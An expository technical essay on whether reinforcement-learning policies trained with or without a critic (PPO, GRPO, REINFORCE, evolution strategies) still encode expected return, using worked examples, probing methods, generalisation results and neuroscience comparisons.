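# Whether a policy still encodes expected return when no critic is deployed with it

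## What a critic is, and where a policy could hold expected return

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, to choose actions by rewarding it for results. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state) and takes an action, and the environment then produces a number (the reward) and a new state. The environment can be a video game, a simulated robot, or a mathematics problem that a language model answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The policy, also called the actor, is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network.

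Many training methods use a critic, a network or part of a network that predicts future reward. The critic helps train the policy, and engineers leave it out when they deploy the policy. Some methods never use one. In both cases, the deployed network outputs actions but no prediction of reward. Researchers disagree about whether its activations, the numbers its internal layers produce as it runs, still contain such a prediction.

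### Return, value and advantage

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The return from step t is the discounted sum

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

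A return is the total reward from a single run, and expected return is the average over all possible runs. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

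In a state with two actions, left worth 2 and right worth 1, a policy that picks each action half the time gives the state a value V of 1.5, so left has an advantage of +0.5 and right of −0.5. If the policy picks left 90% of the time, V is 1.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The value of a state therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, and a policy that held an estimate of V would hold an estimate about its own future behaviour. Adding 100 to both action values raises V by 100 and leaves the advantages unchanged. To pick the better action, a policy needs to encode that left is better than right, but not whether left is worth 2 or 102. Much of the disagreement about whether policies encode expected return comes from this difference.

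In Q-learning, the network outputs an estimate of each action's expected return (Q), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Whether a policy encodes expected return is therefore in question only for networks that output actions directly.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Most methods for training such networks follow the policy gradient. The agent tries an action, observes what follows, and the training algorithm makes that action more probable in proportion to how well things went:

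∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · (G_t − b(s_t)) ]

θ stands for the policy's weights, J for its expected return and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. Moving the weights along ∇log π makes the chosen action more likely, and the bracket sets how far to move them and whether to go forwards or backwards. The baseline b may depend on the state but not on the chosen action. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the baseline does not change the average gradient. For a fixed state, the average of b·∇log π over the policy's own choices equals b times the gradient of the summed action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

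In the two-action state, a baseline removes the noise from the updates without changing their average. Suppose the policy has a single weight, the difference between its scores for left and right, and currently chooses each action half the time. Then ∇log π is +0.5 when it goes left and −0.5 when it goes right. Without a baseline, the update is 2 × 0.5 = +1 after going left and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 after going right, which averages to +0.25. With a baseline of 1.5, both updates are +0.25. If both returns were 100 higher and there were no baseline, the updates would be +51 and −50.5. Their average would still be +0.25, but each update would be about 200 times that size.

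So this kind of training uses expected return to reduce noise. The usual baseline is V(s), which turns the bracket into an estimate of the advantage. A critic is a network that learns to estimate V(s).

### How PPO uses a critic

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which became one of the most widely used methods of this type. The algorithm first runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The critic assigns a value to every state along the way, and for each step the algorithm computes an error

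δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is positive when things turned out better than the critic had predicted. If the critic puts our coin-tossing state at 1.5, and going left pays nothing at once but leads to a state that the critic puts at 2, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 1.98 − 1.5 = 0.48, close to the true advantage of 0.5. Because one step is a short look ahead, PPO usually adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights, (γλ) for the next one, (γλ)² for the one after. A λ near 0 leans on the critic and a λ near 1 leans on the rewards that actually came; Bista gives 0.95 as a common setting.

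The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive estimated advantage and lowering the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability by more than a set percentage (20% in the best setting reported) from its value when the agent collected the data. Meanwhile, the critic trains on the squared error between its predictions and the returns estimated from the batch. The policy's loss treats the advantages as fixed numbers, and Bista's code explicitly blocks gradients through them. Through this loss, the critic therefore scales the policy's updates without sending any gradient into the policy.

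V appears only in δ, and δ is used only to compute updates, so V is no longer needed once the updates stop. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) likewise describes the actor as choosing actions and the critic as estimating value to compute the advantage.

### Shared trunk or separate networks

What remains after the critic is removed depends on whether it shared layers with the actor. With a shared trunk, one stack of layers turns the observation into features, and two small output layers, or heads, take those features as input. One head outputs action probabilities and the other outputs V. With separate networks, the actor and critic each have their own stack and share no weights.

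Schulman and colleagues allowed the policy and critic either to share layers or to be separate networks. For shared layers, they combined the two training signals into one objective, so errors in predicting value alter the same layers that the policy depends on. For their simulated-robot experiments, they used separate networks, and the policy had two hidden layers of 64 units. Sharing is common in practice, especially when the agent learns from images, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The arrangement varies in language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which DeepSeek introduced a critic-free method, describes the critic as typically another model about as large as the policy, whereas Bista describes a value head on the policy model as a frequent arrangement.

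Leaving out the critic removes the entire return predictor when the policy and critic are separate networks, but only the value head when they share layers. In the shared network that Bista gives as code, the last shared layer has 128 units, and the value head has 128 weights and one bias. Removing those 129 numbers leaves every layer that learned to support the critic's predictions. Because the value head is a weighted sum of the shared features, someone could still predict return from those features at the end of training about as well as the critic did.

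*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a hybrid that can keep two networks but periodically trains the actor's own layers to predict return through an extra head. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to their previous values during this training. This process, called value distillation, deliberately puts return information into the policy.

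### Training with no critic

Plain REINFORCE is a policy gradient method that learns only the policy. The agent plays an episode to its end, then the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action and updates the weights by the formula above, with b set to zero or a simple average. A learned, state-dependent baseline is often added, and *Local Pairwise Distance Matching for Backpropagation-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it often shares layers with the policy. Such a baseline is effectively a critic, so it matters whether an experiment used one.

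Evolution strategies do without the policy gradient as well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots this way. They drew n random noise vectors ε_i as long as the weight vector, ran a whole episode with each perturbed set of weights θ + σε_i, recorded the total reward F_i, and moved the weights towards the perturbations that had scored well:

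θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ_i F_i ε_i

where α is the step size and σ the size of the perturbations. No gradient passes backwards through the network. Each episode contributes one number, with no indication of which states along the way were promising. Salimans and colleagues also tested perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε. If such a pair scores 2 and 1, its contribution is 2ε − ε = ε, and a pair scoring 102 and 101 contributes the same. They then replaced the scores by their ranks before each update, which throws away the size of the return altogether and keeps the order.

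Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The baseline is the group's mean score, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

which then feeds a clipped objective like PPO's, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the common case in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If three of four answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing.

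One attraction of GRPO is that it saves memory. PPO on a language model may hold the current policy, a reference copy and a critic, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO drops the critic. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train a much larger general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The group mean is still an estimate of expected return, specifically of V when the question arrives. But the algorithm computes it afresh from finished answers, outside any network, and when only the final answer earns a score, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Nothing in training tracks how expected return changes partway through a solution. A reward model, if there is one, is not a critic either, because it scores finished answers.

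Imitation uses no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations, which for language models is called supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* writes its gradient in the same form as those of the other methods, as ∇log π times a coefficient, which is the constant 1 for imitation and the normalised score for GRPO. Any information the demonstrations hold about return reaches the policy only through the demonstrator's choices.

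| Method | Learned return predictor in training? | Does its gradient reach the policy's weights? | Left out at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared trunk | Yes | Yes, through the shared layers | Value head only |
| PPO, separate networks | Yes | No; its estimates only scale the updates | Entire critic network |
| PPG, separate networks | Yes | Yes, through an extra value head on the actor | Critic network and extra head |
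| REINFORCE with learned baseline | Yes | Only if the two share layers | Baseline head or network |
| Plain REINFORCE | No | No predictor | Nothing |
| Evolution strategies | No | No predictor | Perturbed copies of the weights |
| GRPO | No; the group mean is the baseline | No predictor | Reference model, and the reward model or checker |
| Imitation | No | No predictor | Nothing |

Each row describes one stage of training, and a network can pass through several. The policy in *DeepSeekMath* went through text pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before GRPO began. Calling a policy critic-free requires knowing its whole training history.

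### Reading return out of a network

Researchers train a probe to find out whether a policy holds an estimate of expected return that it never outputs. They run the finished policy over many states, save the activations h of some layer, and freeze the network. Then they fit a small model, usually linear with one weight per unit plus a constant, to predict return from those activations, and test it on unseen states. The probe should be simple because a large one could learn to compute return from other information in the activations, even if the policy doesn't.

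The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. If four states have values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, its squared errors sum to 0.5. Guessing the mean of 2.5 every time gives 5, so R² is 0.9. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the mean, and on new data the score can fall below 0.

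A probe's score depends on its target. Individual returns are noisy even when a policy encodes V perfectly. In the coin-tossing state, the return is either 1 or 2 and the value is 1.5, so the returns have a variance of 0.25. If every state is this noisy and the values of different states also have a variance of 0.25, a probe that recovered V exactly would have an R² of only 0.5 against individual returns. A modest R² can therefore result from weak encoding or a noisy target.

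Garcin and colleagues measured the mutual information between a network's features and the return that followed. Mutual information includes everything the features carry about return, in any format, while a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of the features can extract, so the two measures can give different results for the same network.

### Decodable, computed, used

A good probe score supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. For example, an agent in a maze might earn a reward of 1 at the exit, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and be able to quit at any moment for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If it always walks straight to the exit, its expected return from k steps away is about 0.99^k, so quitting gives a higher return when the exit is more than 68 steps away.

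Return is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the policy's activations, and *computed* if the policy itself worked it out. If the screen displays the number of steps to the exit, a probe will recover return from almost any network that lets this number through, and might recover it from the raw screen too. If the screen shows only a map and the activations still reflect the length of the path, the policy has computed return. Telling these cases apart takes controls, such as probing the input as well.

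A policy *uses* expected return if its actions depend on it. We can test this by changing the activations to encode a lower return, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent now quits. The policy doesn't have to compute the return to use it, since it could act on a figure copied from the screen. A network can also compute a quantity that none of its later layers use.

One view is that a policy does not need expected return. Choosing well requires only a ranking of actions, the average policy gradient does not depend on the overall level of return, and a network of limited size does better to use its capacity for what determines the action. Garcin and colleagues argue along these lines that the best representation for an actor can omit value. The opposing view is that an agent that acts well across many situations must carry information about the returns its choices lead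 to, even if no one trained it to report them.

An intermediate possibility is that return is decodable only as a by-product of something else the policy represents. The maze agent has to track its distance from the exit to decide when to quit, and its expected return at distance k, 0.99^k, is nearly linear in k over short distances. A linear probe would therefore find expected return in the network even if the network represented only distance.

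## The view that a policy needs no estimate of return

Researchers who doubt that policies encode expected return start from the fact that a policy earns reward only through its actions. Choosing an action takes less information than predicting the reward that will follow, so a policy could act perfectly without estimating expected return. Some go further and argue that such an estimate can make the policy worse.

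### The average update does not depend on V

If we sum over all actions instead of averaging over sampled ones, the policy gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, give the same formula with integrals in place of sums. Now add to Q any function f that depends on the state but not on the action. The inner sum becomes

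Σ_a ∇π(a|s) [Q(s,a) + f(s)] = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + f(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)

The last term is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, which is also why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. This holds whatever values f takes, even if it is +100 in one state and −7 in the next.

Suppose an agent visits two rooms, one with the earlier pair of returns (2 for left, 1 for right) and one with 100 added to both. If the policy chooses left half the time in both rooms, the average update pushes it towards left equally in each. If the network produced identical activations in the two rooms, the average update would never make them differ, even though V differs by 100. On average, therefore, training does not push the network to represent V.

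Training still depends on differences in return between actions. A state where the wrong action lowers return by 50 affects the weights more than one where it lowers return by 1, so a network too small to get both right will tend to favour the first. The proof also covers only the policy's own loss, and a critic that shares layers with the policy adds its own gradient. Most importantly, the proof gives no reason to expect training to remove V on average either. If the observation contains return, or something close to it such as the distance to the exit, that information can pass through the policy's layers without reducing reward.

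The argument needs no calculus for evolution strategies, because an episode's score depends only on what the agent did. Adding a hidden unit with all-zero outgoing weights to a trained network changes neither its actions nor its scores, whether the unit computes V exactly or always outputs zero.

However, the algorithm scores perturbed copies of the network, so two networks that act identically can have different scores. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) explain in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that the basic form of this search climbs a smoothed score, averaged over random changes to the weights. If a perturbation sets the spare unit's outgoing weight to 0.02, an action's output shifts by 2 when the unit's activation is 100 and doesn't change when the activation is 0. The difference in smoothed score comes from how well each network's behaviour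 survives small changes to the weights, and it shrinks as the perturbations get smaller. It is no particular reason to expect the network to encode return.

### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues claim that the best representation for an actor generally differs from the best one for a critic, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. They call a representation optimal if it loses nothing on the training objective and has the fewest distinct internal states of all the representations that lose nothing.

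In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It observes the specifications for the current line, the parts on the line and which part is up for inspection. A correct decision gets a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or finishes the last part.

Suppose the line holds five parts, a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that never errs has an expected return of 5 before the first part and 1 before the last, but if those two parts are both sound, the correct action is the same for each. The actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", while the critic needs five, one for each number of parts remaining.

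If defects are equally likely anywhere on the line, the actor's two states carry no information about the critic's five. A probe predicting V from them could do no better than output the mean of 3 every time, which gives an R² of 0.

The critic's states are just as useless for acting, since they hold the number of parts left but not whether the current part is sound. Garcin and colleagues say that an agent limited to them should always reject, to avoid ending the episode early. Whether that is the better choice depends on the defect rate. If half the parts are defective, rejecting all five earns 2.5 on average and accepting all five earns about 0.97. If one part in ten is defective, rejecting everything earns 0.5 and accepting everything earns about 3.7. Either way the agent falls well short of the maximum of 5, so their main point holds. A shared representation with limited capacity may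 use that capacity to encode the number of remaining parts and lose what the actor needs.

This argument depends heavily on the requirement to use the fewest states. The policy gradient does not reward a network for having fewer distinct internal states, and a layer with hundreds of units has room for far more than two. The number of parts remaining is also visible in the agent's input. The example shows that an actor can do without information about return, but not that a trained actor will discard it. The actors that Garcin and colleagues trained did carry some information about return.

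### Value as a clue to the training level

Another argument is that return information harms the policy. Researchers often train an agent on a limited set of levels, which are instances of a task such as one assembly line or one game map, and then test it on new ones. An agent that recognises its training levels can memorise what to do in each. On the assembly line, it might learn that three objects mean level 1, where it should reject the triangle. This can fail when a new level also has three objects.

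Garcin and colleagues measure this risk as I(Z;L), the mutual information between the actor's features Z and the identity of the level L. They split the features' information about value into a part that holds within each level and a part that exists because values differ between levels. If some lines have five parts and others have twenty, a value of 12 can occur only on a long line, so features that encode it also reveal which kind of line the agent is on. They prove that I(Z;L) rises with the second part.

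They also prove a ceiling on the generalisation gap, the amount by which average return on the training levels exceeds average return on all levels:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z;L) )

where |L| is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest possible return. In a game with returns between 0 and 10, D is 20. With 200 equally common levels, features that fully identify the level carry ln 200 ≈ 5.3 units of information, and the ceiling is about 4.6. With 10,000 levels it drops to about 0.9. The real gap may be much smaller than the ceiling. Nor can an actor always bring I(Z;L) to zero. If every part on one line is defective, even the ideal two-state actor stays in "reject" there, which gives away something about the line.

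Raileanu and Fergus made a similar argument earlier, in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used Ninja, a game from the Procgen benchmark, which generates levels automatically, and compared two levels whose opening screens differ only in appearance, such as background colour. The agent should move right in both. A standard PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10, given at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening screens have values of about 7.9 and 6.1.

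The agent sees only part of the level, so nothing meaningful on the opening screen shows how long the level is. To predict value accurately, the network has to memorise that a black background goes with a short level and a blue one with a long level. If the policy shares layers with the value function, it may come to depend on backgrounds too.

In support of their account, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents, whose policy and value function shared layers, on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen ones and predicted value less accurately. This fits the account, but training on more levels would make value harder to memorise and improve generalisation even if neither affected the other.

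Their new algorithm is a more direct test. It uses separate policy and value networks and trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value, because the advantage depends less on how many steps remain. It scored 162.3 on unseen Procgen levels, with PPO's score set to 100. A variant whose policy network predicted value did worse on unseen levels in the four games where they tried it.

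They then tried to remove information about time from the policy's features. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to predict which of two moments in an episode came first from the features at each, while training the policy's layers to make that impossible. In a game that gives reward only at the goal, return depends on how many steps remain, so removing information about time should also remove most of the information about return. The score on unseen levels was 163.7, about the same as before, given a standard deviation of about 6 across runs.

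This is some of the best evidence that a policy can act well without information about return, though the score alone doesn't show how thoroughly the training removed that information. Removing it took a special loss, which suggests that Raileanu and Fergus did not expect ordinary training to do so. Their policy network also still learned to predict the advantage, which is a difference between two expected returns.

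Other results complicate the claim that value information does harm. Raileanu and Fergus themselves write that a policy network learning from images relies on the critic's gradients to find useful features, and that simply separating the networks makes training much worse. Garcin and colleagues, however, found that separation improved PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels. They also found that PPG, which trains the actor's layers to predict return, performs very well. In their experiments, value distillation improved performance only when it used large, varied batches of data. They explain that varied data teaches the actor useful facts about value that hold across levels. The argument about levels therefore counts against memorising the values of particular levels, and much less against learning about value in general.

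### Small policies that act well

If acting well required an estimate of return, very simple policies should fail at tasks that require planning ahead. Mania and colleagues trained policies with no hidden layers to control simulated robots. Each action was a weighted sum of the robot's current state measurements, rescaled to similar ranges. Their training method, a relative of evolution strategies, tested each random weight change by both adding it to the weights and subtracting it from them.

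The best linear policies averaged rewards above 11,500 on the Humanoid, a simulated human body that many considered one of the hardest of these tasks. These were the highest rewards in the literature at the time. Standing still for the full 1,000 steps earns a little under 5,000. Across 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the six tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the Humanoid policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

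These policies have no intermediate layer that could compute return, so it could appear only in the input or the actions. Mania and colleagues also tested their method on the linear quadratic regulator, a classic problem in which a controller pushes a system towards zero and is penalized for both distance and effort. A one-dimensional version shows how much the best action and its return can differ. Suppose a push u moves the system from position x to x + u, and the reward at each step is −(x² + u²). The best push is −0.618x, and the expected return is −1.618x². The return is −6.47 at both x = 2 and x = −2, but the best pushes are −1.24 and +1.24.

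This policy consists of a single multiplication. If positions are spread symmetrically around zero, a linear probe on its output would not detect return, but multiplying the square of the output by −4.24 gives the return exactly. A policy can therefore encode return in a form that a linear probe misses, without ever estimating it.

Faccio and colleagues showed how little information some of these tasks need. They trained an evaluator network to choose a small set of made-up states and predict a policy's return from its actions in them. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, they used three of these states and recorded the two-number action that a near-optimal policy took in each. They then trained a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. It earned a return of 355, against 364 for the original policy. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, a network trained in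 the same way on five states and actions earned 2,200, against 2,450 for the policy it copied.

The copies received no rewards and no critic's signal during training, only a few examples of what to do. However, return information helped choose the examples, because the evaluator learned to pick states in which a policy's actions predict its return. Faccio and colleagues also selected the three Swimmer states by hand from a set of five. Other tasks need far more states, and on Walker their method needed at least 50 to earn a return above 2,000. They suggest that some of the most common benchmarks require an agent to learn only a few crucial state-action pairs.

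Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about harder ones. A running robot earns reward as it goes, and it can earn a lot through smooth, well-timed reactions. None of these tasks offers a choice like the one in the maze, where the agent can quit for a guaranteed reward and has to compare that with the return from carrying on.

### Value-free control in animals

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, hold that the brain gives each option a value on a common scale and then compares the values. They often place this process in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes some of the evidence, including orbitofrontal neurons that respond to smells predicting a particular juice and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it.

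Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may make many choices without computing how much each item is worth. An item's worth corresponds to reward rather than expected return, but part of their argument also applies to expected return, because they propose that the brain learns a policy directly instead.

They illustrate this with an actor-critic agent choosing between four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Training can end with the actor's weights at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent then always chooses one of the best actions, but its weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic still estimates the state's value, but not the values of the individual actions.

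Supporters of this view also cite evidence from behaviour. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two other options was less likely to bring a punishment. Later they chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. They tended to pick the punishing option, even though it could only lose and the other could only win. An agent that stored values would not do this, but one that stored preferences might, because the punishing option had been the preferred choice in its pair and the rewarding option had not.

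Hayden and Niv are also cautious about reading value out of neural recordings, and their reasons apply to probes. In one study, a classifier could tell from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a monkey had been offered. They point out that the neurons might identify four familiar outcomes without placing them on a scale. A stricter test would check whether two offers of 0.1 ml together produce the same response as one of 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had run such a test.

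Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose learning a policy directly as a minimal model of operant behaviour, meaning behaviour that animals learn from its consequences. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) tested the idea in mice learning to collect a reward that follows a cue after a delay. It compared a model that learns values with a REINFORCE-type model that learns a policy, both with the same number of adjustable parameters. The policy model fitted the behaviour of the nine mice significantly better. This supports the view that the mice learn a policy directly, although a good fit to behaviour can't rule out a value signal elsewhere in the brain.

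*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) replies that policy-gradient models can choose actions without representing value but need it to learn, because the standard goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise expected return. If this is right, an animal that keeps learning throughout its life would need to keep some representation of value. A deployed network with fixed weights only has to act, and the paper accepts that this can be done without representing value.

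Experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled the dispute. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region helps compare values. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that electrical stimulation there can bias choices, but that damaging or silencing the region has given conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports one of the negative results. A review, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), describes evidence that part of the region and a neighbouring area track the rate at which people trade money for other rewards, such as the sight of attractive faces.

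Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, note that animals can make simple value-based choices without the orbitofrontal cortex if they have experienced the outcomes directly. The paper describes another view, in which the region represents the structure of a task, which the brain can use to predict outcomes, including their value. In the maze, the corresponding representation would be of the agent's distance from the exit.

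## The view that a good policy must carry return information

Researchers who expect a policy to carry information about return also argue that if an agent acts well, its outputs or memory must vary measurably with some quantity related to return. Depending on the task, that quantity can be the gap in return between two actions or the rate at which return changes from one state to the next. Only some tasks require expected return itself.

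### Policies that stay partly random

Many training methods add a reward bonus for random action choices so that the agent keeps exploring. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for one that picks between two actions with equal probability. A temperature τ converts entropy into units of reward. If the bonus counts at every step of the episode, the best policy's action probabilities are simply related to return.

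Consider one state, and let Q(s,a) include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. The best policy maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Now define

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and p(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they are themselves a possible policy. Rearranging the definition gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log p(a), and substituting this into the first expression turns it into

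V(s) − τ Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / p(a))

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p, and taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) derive a slightly more general form of this relation in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, using a penalty for departing from a reference policy instead of the entropy bonus. Anyone who knows τ can calculate the advantage from the action probabilities, without a probe.

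The observer can't calculate the level of return. With τ = 1, in the earlier state where left is worth 2 and right is worth 1, V is log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31. The log-probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, so the policy goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. If the two actions are worth 102 and 101, V rises to 102.31, but the probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27. In both cases the log-probabilities differ by 1, which is the gap between the values of the two actions, but they don't reflect the extra 100.

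The level can be recovered with a record of the rewards. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any sequence of actions under the best policy,

V(s_1) − γ^(t−1) V(s_t) = Σ_i γ^(i−1) [r_i − τ log π(a_i|s_i)]

where the sum runs over the steps from s_1 to s_t. If going left pays 2 and ends the episode, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.31 = 2.31, which is V. If it pays 102, the result is 102.31. The policy supplies the 0.31 in both cases and the reward supplies the rest. A deployed policy usually receives no rewards, so it can't do this sum.

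Nachum and colleagues also train a single network as both actor and critic, and write that the actor can serve as its own critic. That network outputs Q for every action, including the overall level of the Q values as well as the differences between them, and the algorithm calculates both V and the action probabilities from these outputs. An ordinary policy network outputs a score for each action, and adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Schulman and colleagues split the gradient of the squared error in predicting Q into a policy gradient and a second term that trains V to match the observed return. The policy gradient alone determines Q only up to a constant in each state, as *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) also notes. The second term, which is the gradient of a critic's loss, is needed to fix that constant.

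Trained policies satisfy the relation only loosely. PPO's usual entropy bonus counts the entropy of the current step and ignores how an action affects entropy later. If a policy could set its probabilities separately in each state and trained to convergence, its log-probabilities would still equal the advantage divided by τ, plus a constant for each state, but that advantage would count only rewards. Real networks share weights between states, and training usually stops early. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the typical advantage halves, a gap of 1 between two actions' advantages then has twice the effect on their log-probabilities, so no fixed factor converts log-probabilities back to reward.

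The temperature is usually low as well. Schulman and colleagues used τ = 0.01 for Atari games, where a gap of 1 makes the better action e^100 times as probable as the worse one, so the worse one never occurs in practice. At a temperature of zero, the best policy always takes the best action, and its probabilities show only which action that is.

### Fitting the advantage with the policy's own gradient

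Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) connected policies to return by a different route in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Replacing the true Q in the policy gradient with a learned approximation generally pushes the policy in a slightly wrong direction, but they identified a kind of approximation that avoids this error.

The approximation to Q must be a weighted sum of the score features, w·∇log π(a|s). These features are the entries of the vector ∇log π(a|s) in the policy gradient, one for each weight in the policy. The weights w must minimise the squared error against Q over the states and actions that the policy encounters. The remaining error is then uncorrelated with every score feature. The policy gradient multiplies Q by the same features, so the remaining error contributes nothing to the gradient, as *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement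 Learning with General Utilities* (2022) shows.

Any weighted sum of score features averages to zero over the policy's own choices, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The advantage also averages to zero in every state, so such a sum can match it. No part of V can be matched this way, because V is the same for every action in a state.

In the two-action state, the policy's score feature can fit the advantages but not V. For the earlier single-weight policy that picks each action half the time, this feature is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Fitting w times the feature to the returns of 2 and 1 gives w = 1, so the fitted values are +0.5 and −0.5, which are exactly the advantages. The remaining error is 1.5 for both actions, which is V. With returns of 102 and 101, w is still 1 and the remaining error is 101.5. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic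 algorithms* (2026) shows more generally that subtracting a state-dependent baseline from Q doesn't change the best w, and that V is the baseline that leaves the smallest error.

Score features are gradients, while a probe reads activations, but the two meet at the output layer. In a softmax policy, the last layer gives each action a score that is a weighted sum of the activations h below it, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The score features of this layer's weights combine into

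v_a·h − Σ_b π(b|s) v_b·h

where v_a is the part of w that belongs to action a. This is a linear probe on h for each action, minus the policy's average over the probes. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same subtraction for policies built on fixed features.

The best fit can still be very poor. Suppose a network produces the same activations in two equally common states. Left is better by 1 in one state and right is better by 1 in the other, and the policy picks each action half the time. The best fit is then zero everywhere, with an R² of 0. The gradient computed from it is still correct, because the two states' contributions to the true gradient cancel. The theorem shows that the error in the fit doesn't distort training, even when the fit explains almost none of the advantage.

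The fit also gets worse as training succeeds. According to Schulman and colleagues, Kakade showed that the best w is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix times the policy gradient. At a peak of expected return, the policy gradient is zero, so w is zero and the score features predict none of the remaining advantage. An entropy bonus changes this. For a softmax output layer with the usual bonus, setting the total gradient to zero shows that the best fit to the advantage is τ times the policy's log-probability, shifted to average zero in each state. This is the same relation as for partly random policies, but here it is only the best linear fit, and the quality of that fit is unknown.

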